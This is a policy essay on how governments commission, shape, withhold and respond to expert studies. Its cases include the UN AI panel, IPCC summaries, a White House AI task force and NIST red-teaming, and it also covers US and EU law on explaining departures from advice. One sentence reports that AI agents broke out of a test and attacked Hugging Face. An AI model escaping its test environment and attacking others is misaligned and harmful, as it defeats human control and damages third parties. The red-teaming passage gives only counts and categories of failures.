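The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating its AI panel without a vote, but the United States demanded a vote on the list of members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and its companion forum a "significant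 overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine's delegate objected that the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Two Americans were able to join the panel despite their government's vote because members do not represent their countries.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July. The panel first met in March and, according to the report, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. UN staff helped draft and edit the report, and answered to the panel on content. In a notice, the panel claims "full discretion" over the report's content and adds that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations.

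The notice also describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this obscures disagreements the panel was supposed to document. At the February vote, the British delegate had urged the new members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. Tucker and colleagues could not find a published procedure in July.

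Without a record of dissent, a minister who dislikes one of the panel's findings can easily dismiss it by supposing that several of the 40 members rejected it, and nobody outside the panel can check. A footnote recording that two members dissented, and why, would look like a weakness in the report but would make the finding harder to dismiss.

### What states did with the report

At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said in a United Nations press release that the realities the report described were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Verified" is too strong a word for a synthesis of existing research, especially since Tucker and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on what AI systems can do comes from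 their developers or from groups close to them.

Neither man claimed that governments agreed with the findings. Guterres's point about knowledge holds even without an approval procedure, because a state that has received a public warning cannot later plead ignorance. The state can still say it found the warning unconvincing.

Five days after the launch, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presented its report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the responses. The European Union's statement stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while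 most other groups put safety first.

None of this amounts to accepting or rejecting the panel's findings, and the UN General Assembly had not asked states to do either. Under its resolution, the diplomats who chair each Dialogue write a summary of it. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027. The chairs of that Dialogue will then consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, working from the earlier summaries and other contributions. A finding could pass from the scientists' report into a diplomatic text, but only in the form the diplomats chose.

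Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They made no recommendations. Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, said they wanted to keep the work from becoming politicised.

### The climate panel: approval line by line

The IPCC works much like the AI panels until its final stage. According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate experts, a bureau chooses authors from them, and the authors revise their chapters through several rounds of outside review. They describe how likely a conclusion is in standard terms tied to numerical ranges.

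The last step is approving the *Summary for Policymakers*, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Government delegates go through it line by line, and a sentence stays in only if no delegation blocks it. The scientists attend to make sure each change still fits the underlying chapters. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating their text.

Because government delegates can object to every line of an IPCC summary before it is approved, their governments can no longer claim that activists wrote it or that the scientists overstated their case. But approval also removes some of the content, as it did with the 2014 report on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter after the Berlin approval session that governments would agree to his part of the summary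 only once almost three-quarters of the text had been cut. Any passage that made a single government uncomfortable was at risk. He suggested that "Summary *by* Policymakers" would be a better title. Delegates also removed material that sorted countries' emissions by income group. David Victor and two co-authors discussed the removal in *Science* later that year. The underlying chapters kept the detail, but far fewer people read them.

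An AI panel would face the same difficulty. The UN panel's summary includes an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Delegates in Berlin fought over this kind of comparison between countries, and either government might want the estimate removed.

An approval session adds less time than the length of an IPCC cycle might suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations puts a cycle at six to seven years, but writing and review take up most of that, and an approval session lasts a week or two, even when it overruns. A six-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, which would mean 10 to 18 doublings in six years. An AI panel could hold an approval session without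 slowing to the IPCC's pace. Holding one for every update would be harder, since Bengio's team published two updates between its first and second editions.

Approval also commits governments to less than it seems to. In October 2018 the IPCC's member governments, including the United States, approved the summary of a report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" that report. The State Department said that welcoming it would mean endorsing it, and that the United States had not endorsed the findings. In its view, approving a sentence as a fair summary of the science was different from adopting it as government policy or belief. The distinction is valid, but it is harder to explain to the public than a disclaimer on a report the government never approved.

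| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Chair | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints | A bureau, from nominations |
| What governments do with the draft | Their nominees comment | The resolution gives them no role | Their delegates approve each line |
| Who settles the wording | The Chair and writers | The panel | Governments and authors together |
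| Where disagreement shows | Footnotes or an appendix, under the 2024 rules | A general statement that members need not endorse every point | Standard terms for uncertainty, mostly |
| What a participating government can still deny | That it agrees with the findings | That it agrees with the findings or had any say in them | That it has adopted the findings as its own position |

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

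Whether approval is worth its drawbacks depends on what makes a report influential. Research on environmental assessments, notably *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) and a later study by Riousset and colleagues (2017), ties influence to three qualities. A report is relevant if it answers questions that decision-makers face. It is credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound. It is legitimate if its intended users think the process was fair and took their interests and values seriously. A report that lacks one of these can fail however strong it is on the others, and Cash and colleagues found that efforts to improve one often weakened another. The Berlin session fits this finding, since the delegates gained a summary that every government could accept but lost detail that some of them could have used.

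Legitimacy, credibility and relevance are all judgments by particular audiences, which makes the AI reports hard to score. The vote of 117 to 2 gave the UN panel a kind of legitimacy that no other AI study has, but it made no difference to the government that hosts most of the leading developers. The panel's credibility is more open to doubt. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests, although candidates had to disclose conflicts when they were nominated. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also think the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk compared with the harms of existing systems, which is partly a complaint about relevance. Governments that had ranked capacity-building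 first might well agree. However, some participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues welcomed the report for taking the UN's attention beyond capacity-building.

The International AI Safety Report gains credibility from its named Chair, long review and published way of recording dissent. Its legitimacy is less secure because a single government, Britain's, commissioned it, still helps to staff it and owns the text. Britain has described its role as temporary, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for the report.

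Yet there are signs that the report has influenced lawmakers whose governments never approved its text. Participants in the same July discussion said that its division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic harm appears in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report. These remarks are anonymous and second-hand, and similar categories do not prove that Chinese drafters took them from the report. Government approval may matter less for a way of classifying risks, which drafters can adopt quietly, than for a finding that one government wants to hold another to.

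## How governments steer a study through its instructions, members and release

A government can influence a study without voting on its wording. It writes the terms of reference, the instructions on what the authors must examine and what they must leave out. It also chooses the authors and usually decides whether to release the study. Most of these choices are lawful, and somebody has to make them. But a reader who sees a disclaimer that the views belong to the authors still does not know why the government chose those authors or which questions it told them to avoid.

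### The Super Intelligence Force's charter

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for the technology. It would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility for them (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The members include Vice President JD Vance, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and venture capitalist David Sacks,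 who was Trump's first AI czar, take part from outside the administration.

Most of the task force's members would normally receive a study of AI risk rather than write one. Because they include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, their report could hardly carry a notice that its views are not the government's. Its recommendations still go to the president, who can decline them, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the task force as "a group of advisers".

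The Wall Street Journal reported the charter's contents, and other outlets repeated its quotations. Under the charter, the force will plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition", as quoted in The Standard's *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. (Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.) The force will also review how companies report hacks and breaches to the government, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", meaning powers that officials already have. Officials told the Journal that the government would still rely mainly on industry to manage risk.

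None of this strictly forbids the force to recommend a new law. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* lists possible steps by Congress among the things the force will examine. In an interview with Curi for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), Kupor suggested that the work might end with AI regulation divided among several agencies. But the charter makes some recommendations harder to argue for than others. A member who wants to license developers, as Harris and colleagues did, must first show that licensing is not the overregulation the force exists to prevent, whereas one who proposes better incident reporting need not. Everyone can agree to prevent overregulation, since by definition it means too much regulation, so the dispute over how much is too much is left to the drafting.

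Clayton has also answered one of the disputed questions in advance. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal, adding that coming second would increase the dangers from adversaries. Harris and colleagues had argued that the race itself was dangerous, a factual claim that a study of AI risk could be expected to examine. But according to Clayton, quoted in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, the president had asked for a group that would ensure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence". A finding that slower development would be safer would therefore contradict the group's assignment as well as the policy.

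The study's authors also know what their client thinks. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that in September Trump had told a technology conference that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax", though he conceded that "we have to be careful". According to Kupor, Trump told Curi to keep innovation free of bottlenecks and America ahead while finding a safe path forward.

The force may still surprise its critics, because its members disagree. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Curi also describes Sacks and Michael as wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Bessent's own position is mixed, because he publicly called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist the day before Trump announced the force.

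### A study inside the study

The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120 days it has to report (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an advisory committee, to report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026).

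The last phrase is broad enough to cover an AI system escaping human direction, which was a practical concern by then because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test that summer and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The three areas do not include job losses, although NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes widespread alarm about them before the midterm elections. Clayton said that the Department of Labor would handle workforce and economic effects, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. This division of work is defensible, but someone who reads only the PCAST report could think that the government's experts had no concerns about employment, when the government had not asked them about it.

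Clayton also said that Sacks would lead the risk study. Sacks co-chairs PCAST, which will conduct the study, and takes part in the task force that commissioned it. Curi counts him among those wary of regulation. Gladstone's founders had briefed a State Department bureau before it hired their company, but they did not sit on the body that received their report. Sacks's double role does not settle what PCAST will find, since other members can object. How much their presence protects the study depends on whether outsiders can watch the council's discussions. FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI* reports that when an earlier PCAST finished a report on AI in scientific research in April 2024, its members discussed it in public for nearly an hour and then voted for it unanimously. A similar session on the risk study would let outsiders see whether any member questioned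 its scope.

The government has begun carrying out its policy before the study is finished. In September the administration persuaded leading AI companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The White House account of the force's first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules, and in November the members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. On 3 December, members of the force met the companies and announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the force's report is due. The report could still recommend changes, but by then the government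 will have spent months carrying out an approach that a study of the risks might have questioned.

The same preference appears in the instructions to a related Justice Department body, which coordinates with the force. Its founding memorandum, dated 13 October, instructs it to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

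### Five authors on climate science

Instructions matter less when a government already knows the authors' views. In 2025 the American Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five people to review climate science for his department: the physicist Steven Koonin, the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five were known for arguing that mainstream assessments overstate the dangers of warming or the certainty of the science. The Climate Working Group, as the department called them, started in early April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft.

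The department published their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, on 29 July 2025. The five concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that very aggressive policies to cut emissions could do more harm than good. In a foreword, Wright wrote that he had chosen the authors for their rigour and honesty and had exerted no control over their conclusions. That may well be true, but anyone who had read the five authors' earlier work could have predicted the report's general direction, so he had little need to control what they concluded.

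On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Such a finding has legal force because the Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles once it makes one about them. The EPA's main argument was that the Act did not give it authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. As an alternative, it argued that the science was less certain than it had believed in 2009, citing a draft of the working group's report. The agency had used a version dated May, before the public could read any of the report.

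On 2 September more than 85 climate scientists submitted a joint review of over 400 pages, alleging errors and selective citation in the report. Two weeks later the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, published an assessment concluding that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in a federal court in Massachusetts on 12 August 2025 over how Wright had formed the group. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The government argued that the Act did not apply because the five had only exchanged facts and information with officials, which the Act permits. Wright dissolved the group in early September, and the government then argued that little remained for the court to decide. Judge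 William Young rejected the claim of exemption that month, and on 30 January 2026 he ruled that the department had broken the law. He ruled on the procedure and did not decide whether the five were right about the climate.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding. The final rule rested on the legal argument about the agency's authority, and in it the EPA stated that it was not relying on the working group's report. The agency had known about the lawsuit since August and about the scientists' objections since September, and either would have been reason enough not to base a rule on the report. Young's ruling, which came only two weeks before the final rule, may not have been what led the EPA to set the report aside.

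The agency left the report out of the final rule because of how Wright had chosen the group, but the policy it had supported went ahead anyway. Opponents had spent months refuting science that the agency no longer needed. By then the report had already helped officials politically, because it allowed them to present the proposal in July as a response to new scientific doubts.

Supporters of the group reasonably argue that official assessments can suffer from groupthink, and that a government may want a team of critics to look for mistakes. Such a team isn't expected to be balanced. But the EPA used the critics' draft as evidence of the state of the science, and a balanced group would have been more suitable for that purpose. An AI study by five people who all expect catastrophe, or who all dismiss it, would have the same problem.

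### Test results that stayed inside government

In August 2025 the magazine Wired reported on an AI study that nobody outside government could read. The study came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. At a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, dozens of researchers had spent two days "red teaming" AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They found 139 new ways to do so, including ways to make the systems leak personal data or produce misinformation.

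The exercise also tested NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. Some participants found some of its risk categories too loosely defined to be useful. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that it was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. A former insider said that publishing had already become difficult under Biden.

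These accounts are anonymous, so they are weak evidence of anyone's motives. If they are accurate, officials held the report back because they guessed their future superiors would dislike it, and the new administration didn't need to suppress it. Companies using NIST's guidance probably lost the most, because they could have learned from the report where the guidance failed in practice.

NIST also houses the American government's centre for testing AI models, which the administration recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre used to publish results. In autumn 2025, for example, it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged weaker than American models on performance and security. Anyone who thought the comparison unfair could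 look at the tests and say why.

By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to start reporting informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

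Critics worry that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no formal order for a legislator to ask about. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". He also thought the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

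Others reply that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument deserves some weight, because the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and a small office with no permanent leader can easily be ignored. An independent evaluator whom nobody consults may do less good than a dependent one whose warnings reach the president. But the argument is a much weaker defence of not publishing, since the centre could report to the White House and also publish its results, perhaps after a short delay. Publication would also make the critics' main fear easier to test, because outside researchers who had tested the same model could challenge a softened finding.

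There are good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how to defeat an AI model's safeguards could help attackers until the developer fixes the fault. The crash-test data that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes does not create this risk. Companies may also refuse to share confidential details if they expect them to be published. These reasons support removing some passages or delaying publication until a fault is fixed, but they do not explain why a centre would publish nothing, and they apply poorly to NIST's report on the weaknesses of its own guidance.

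Keeping a study private prevents the uses that give a published one its political force. A journalist or legislator who wants to cite a finding needs a text that others can check. For NIST's exercise they have only Wired's description, which gives the number of failures but not enough detail to judge how serious each one was or whether the tests were sound. If officials say that an unpublished report does not represent their views, outsiders cannot tell which views they mean. Outsiders also cannot check whether the government has answered the recommendations, or write a rebuttal. The climate scientists were able to write their 400-page rebuttal within five weeks of publication because they had the report.

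Officials can still use findings they have withheld. The Commerce Department's voluntary reviews have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. If the centre's test results inform those reviews, they may affect when a model reaches the public, while users and rival researchers cannot find out what the testers saw. A government can also publish a conclusion without the analysis behind it. In its statement of 3 December, the White House repeated "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Unlike the findings of studies with disclaimers, the government states this one as its own, so anyone may cite it as official, but readers would need the analysis to judge whether it is right.

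Congress may be able to obtain some of the missing documents. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, which would let their committees subpoena the centre's test results. But the committees would first need to know that a document exists, and NIST's report was finished more than six months before Wired described it.

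## What the law requires when officials depart from expert advice

Officials are almost always free to reject the advice in an expert study. Laws differ on whether officials must explain the rejection, who must receive the explanation, and whether a court will examine it.

### What a client owes its contractor

The State Department had to pay Gladstone for the report, but no general rule required the department to respond to it, act on it, or explain why it had done neither.

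The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the main American law on outside advice, probably doesn't cover a company paid to write a report. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an advisory committee as a "committee, board, commission, council, conference, panel, task force, or other similar group" that the government sets up or uses to obtain advice. Contractors are not on the list, and such a company would be an odd fit for "similar group".

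A contractor's findings can still matter in court when a federal agency issues a rule, because judges expect the agency to have considered the important evidence, whoever wrote it. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, restated the principle that an agency may not overlook "a relevant and significant aspect of a problem". Suppose the Commerce Department proposed a licensing rule for frontier AI and a member of the public submitted Gladstone's report as a comment. The department would have to address any serious point in the report that bore on the rule. It would have to do the same if the point came from a university or an AI company, so the State Department's commissioning of the report would not add to that obligation.

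### Committees advise and officials decide

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011), an assessment of the law, the act followed extensive hearings in 1970 and 1971 and responded to the problems of unbalanced committees. For the first time, Congress required advisory committees to have balanced membership and hold public meetings.

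Section 1002(b)(6) of the Act states that the function of committees "should be advisory only". Under section 1008(b), decisions on the matters a committee reports on are made "solely" by the President or a federal officer, unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise. The Act therefore expressly protects an official's power to reject a committee's advice.

The Act regulates how the committee works. The membership should be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and neither the appointing official nor a special interest should inappropriately influence the advice. Meetings are open unless the President or the head of the agency gives written reasons for closing them. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public may inspect its working papers, subject to the usual exemptions for government records. The balance rule is weaker than it appears,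 because it instructs congressional committees on how to draft legislation and applies to the President and agency heads only "to the extent" that it is applicable. It still has some force, as shown by the Energy Department's loss in the case over its Climate Working Group.

When a committee that advises the President "submits a public report to the President", the Federal Advisory Committee Act also requires him or his delegate to send Congress a report within a year "stating either proposals for action or reasons for inaction". This requirement is now section 1005(b) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. It was section 6(b) of the Act until Congress renumbered the law in December 2022, and older books cite it that way.

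The duty to reply to Congress does not cover some prominent advice. The International Security Advisory Board wrote its 2023 report on AI for the State Department, so presumably no reply was required. The Act's definition also excludes committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, which have separate rules. Under this section, a president can receive a major Academy study without replying to Congress, but must reply when a presidential committee issues a public report, even if the committee is small and the subject minor.

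### Would the President have to answer his science council?

The duty would probably apply to the AI risk study that PCAST, the President's science council, is preparing, if the council publishes the study and submits it to the President. A September 2023 executive order continued the council as an advisory committee under the Act. President Trump has since set up his own version of the council, but a group of outside experts that advises the President meets the Act's definition of an advisory committee whichever order creates it.

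The administration could legally avoid this duty. Trump's Super Intelligence Force commissioned the study, and if the council delivers it only to the force, officials could argue that nobody has submitted a report to the President. The duty also applies only to public reports, so if the study stays confidential, no deadline starts and the administration does not have to answer Congress.

If the council submitted its study as a public report in February 2027, when the force's own report is due, the President would have until February 2028 to reply. By then, the voluntary accord with AI companies would have been running for well over a year. The reply could also be short, since the Act sets no standard for the "reasons for inaction", and section 1005 sets no penalty for a president who doesn't reply. A lawsuit would face an obstacle too, because the Supreme Court has held that the President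 is not an "agency" under the general statute on judicial review. Congress would mostly have to enforce the duty itself, by holding hearings or embarrassing the White House.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the Super Intelligence Force itself. The Act covers task forces, except those made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks take part from outside the administration. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that outsiders who attend meetings do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. Whether the exception applies therefore depends on whether Rice or Sacks has either power. The Act also lets the director of national intelligence exempt committees that his office establishes or uses, for national security reasons. Jay Clayton holds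 that post and leads the force, although the White House set it up.

### When a statute demands reasons

Some statutes require only consultation, such as the British law under which ministers must consult an advisory council before changing drug controls. The American Clean Air Act goes further. The EPA sets national limits for common air pollutants under the act and reviews them every five years. In 1977, Congress created the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee to review the science behind the limits and recommend changes.

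Under section 307(d)(3), when the EPA proposes a limit, its proposal must set out or summarise the committee's findings and recommendations. If the proposal "differs in any important respect" from the recommendations, it must include "an explanation of the reasons for such differences". Section 307(d)(6) extends the duty to the final rule. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit said that the EPA "is not bound" by the advice but "must fully explain its reasons for any departure".

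The duty works because the five-year review requires the agency to either keep or change each limit. Anyone with standing can then challenge that decision in court, including people who think the limit is too weak.

In American Farm Bureau, the EPA lost a case over its annual limit on fine particles, which are at most 2.5 micrometres across and come mainly from combustion. In 2006 the EPA had kept the limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. The committee relied partly on three studies of short-term exposure, covering eight Canadian cities, Santa Clara County in California, and Phoenix. All three reported harm to health where the annual average was already below 15. The EPA said it did not dispute the committee's facts but thought it "more appropriate" to use such studies to set the daily limit.

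The EPA's reply stated its preference without giving a reason. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had "failed adequately to explain its reason for not accepting" the advice. In 1997 the EPA had used short-term studies to set the annual limit, and its explanation for changing its approach did not persuade the judges either.

The committee wrote a further letter on 29 September 2006, shortly after the head of the EPA had signed the rule, and the court refused to read it because it was not part of the record on which he had decided. The court also refused to consider an argument that the agency's lawyers first made in their brief. Experts who want their objections to count in court must therefore make them before the decision, and officials must also have their reasons ready by then.

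Analysis by the EPA's own scientists contributed to the agency's defeat in court. Section 307(d)(3) mentions only the committee and a few other outside bodies, but the court also considered the staff's analysis when it judged whether the agency had reasoned properly. According to Legal Planet's commentary on the ruling, *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), the staff featured nearly as prominently as the committee. Government scientists who test AI models could one day have a similar indirect influence, provided that a regulator is writing rules and their findings are in the record.

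The court sent the annual limit back to the EPA to reconsider rather than imposing the committee's recommendation. It left the limit in force in the meantime because striking it down would have removed the protection it already gave. In December 2012, the agency lowered the limit to 12, below the range the committee had recommended in 2006. During those six years, people were exposed to the pollution levels the old limit allowed.

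### Science gets a scientific answer

State of Mississippi concerned ozone, and this time the EPA won on the main point. In 2006 all 23 scientists on the committee's ozone panel advised lowering the limit from 0.08 parts per million to between 0.060 and 0.070. The agency chose 0.075. Some states and environmental groups sued because they thought this limit was too weak, and Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought it was too strict.

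The D.C. Circuit held that the kind of reason the EPA must give depends on the kind of advice it rejects. If the agency disputes the committee's science, it needs "a sound scientific reason". It may also accept the science and explain that it made a different policy choice, for example about how much risk to tolerate. It may not cite "substantial uncertainty" without explaining why the evidence is too weak. The EPA's general remarks about declining certainty would have been unacceptable if the committee had concluded, as a matter of science, that harm was likely at 0.070.

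The committee wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070, but never explained whether it believed that people would fall ill at that level or only thought the level prudent. It also conceded that it was uncertain what level would fully protect health. The court treated the choice between 0.070 and 0.075 as a policy disagreement, which Congress had left to the EPA to decide.

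The evidence shows why the distinction was hard to draw. Two laboratory studies had exposed 30 people each to ozone, and at most six of them lost 10 per cent or more of their lung function at levels below 0.08. One of the panel's scientists called the number of data points "pitiful". Another thought the results at 0.06 might be normal variation in people's breathing. The researcher who ran the studies criticised those who drew strong conclusions from them. Yet the panel's recommendation was unanimous, which suggests that its members agreed more readily on a cautious limit than on what the experiments had proved.

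The EPA did lose on a second ozone limit, the one that protects crops and other plants. The committee wanted a limit on exposure over a whole growing season, set at no more than 15 units (parts per million multiplied by hours). The agency instead reused the eight-hour limit it had set for human health, and defended this by comparing that limit with a seasonal level of 21 units. It never explained why 21 would protect plants adequately, and the court sent the limit back to the agency.

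Under a similar statute, an AI advisory committee would have to separate its scientific findings from its policy recommendations, as the ozone case shows. A regulator could decline a recommendation such as "Developers should need a licence above this amount of computing power" on policy grounds, but would need evidence to reject a finding such as "Models above this level can give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon." The International AI Safety Report already keeps to findings, for diplomatic reasons, and its format would suit such a law. However, experts would have some incentive to sound more certain than they are if they knew that firm scientific claims get a fuller answer. The comments on the ozone studies are a useful safeguard because they let the judges see doubts that the joint recommendation had played down.

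By late 2026, no American AI committee had this kind of protection. Congress had not yet passed a general law on frontier AI to which it could add a duty to give reasons.

### Adopting someone else's assessment

An agency that agrees with an outside report can use it to justify its own decision. The EPA's 2009 endangerment finding on greenhouse gases relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC, the U.S. Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. Opponents argued that the agency had delegated its judgment to these bodies. In Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that the EPA had reviewed the existing science and reached its own conclusion, and did not have to redo research that others had already done and assessed.

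A disclaimer in an expert report would not prevent a regulator from relying on the report. Suppose a regulator with power over AI cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence that models can help attackers break into computer systems. The report would still not represent the views of any government, as its notice says, but the regulator's finding would be official, and the regulator would have to defend it. Companies could argue that the underlying studies were too old or too few, and the regulator would have a poor reply if it had accepted the panel's conclusion without checking those studies.

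Judges who hear such a challenge review the agency's reasoning and don't decide which scientists are right. In State of Mississippi, the D.C. Circuit quoted its 2012 ruling to explain that it asks only whether "substantial evidence" in the whole record supports the agency's conclusion. This test gives agencies wide discretion, so a study can be good enough to support a rule without obliging the agency to adopt one. An agency can also sometimes avoid the scientific dispute by acting on legal grounds, as the EPA did when it withdrew the endangerment finding.

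### The Pfizer judgment

European law imposes a comparable duty without a special statute for each subject. The treaties require EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (case T-13/99), the Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two main courts, explained how this duty applies when an institution rejects scientific advice.

The case was about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer, according to *Precautionary principle*, an article on the court's case law. Denmark banned the additive in 1998, fearing that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. Doctors had few other drugs for some of those infections. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition examined the Danish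 evidence and concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned it across the EU anyway, along with three other antibiotics.

Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban. The judges reasoned that the committee's opinion did not bind the institutions, because scientists have expertise but no democratic mandate or political responsibility for the result. An institution could reject the committee's conclusion and still rely on parts of its analysis. But it had to give specific reasons for departing from the opinion. Those reasons had to be of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion, so a minister's hunch or an appeal to caution alone would not be enough.

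The Council met the standard. It had used some of the committee's analysis and drawn on reports by international and national bodies that were worried about resistance. The Court of First Instance (2002) announced on 11 September that it had upheld the ban. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the claim that the institutions had breached their duty to state reasons, according to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002). As in the ozone case, the judges asked whether officials had reasoned properly from evidence and did not settle the science themselves.

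On the same day, the court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, in a case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma. The institutions had not obtained a committee opinion on that substance. The court allowed this only as an exception, where other safeguards ensured that the decision had an objective scientific basis. Without that limit, an institution that expected unwelcome advice could avoid the duty to answer it by not asking for it.

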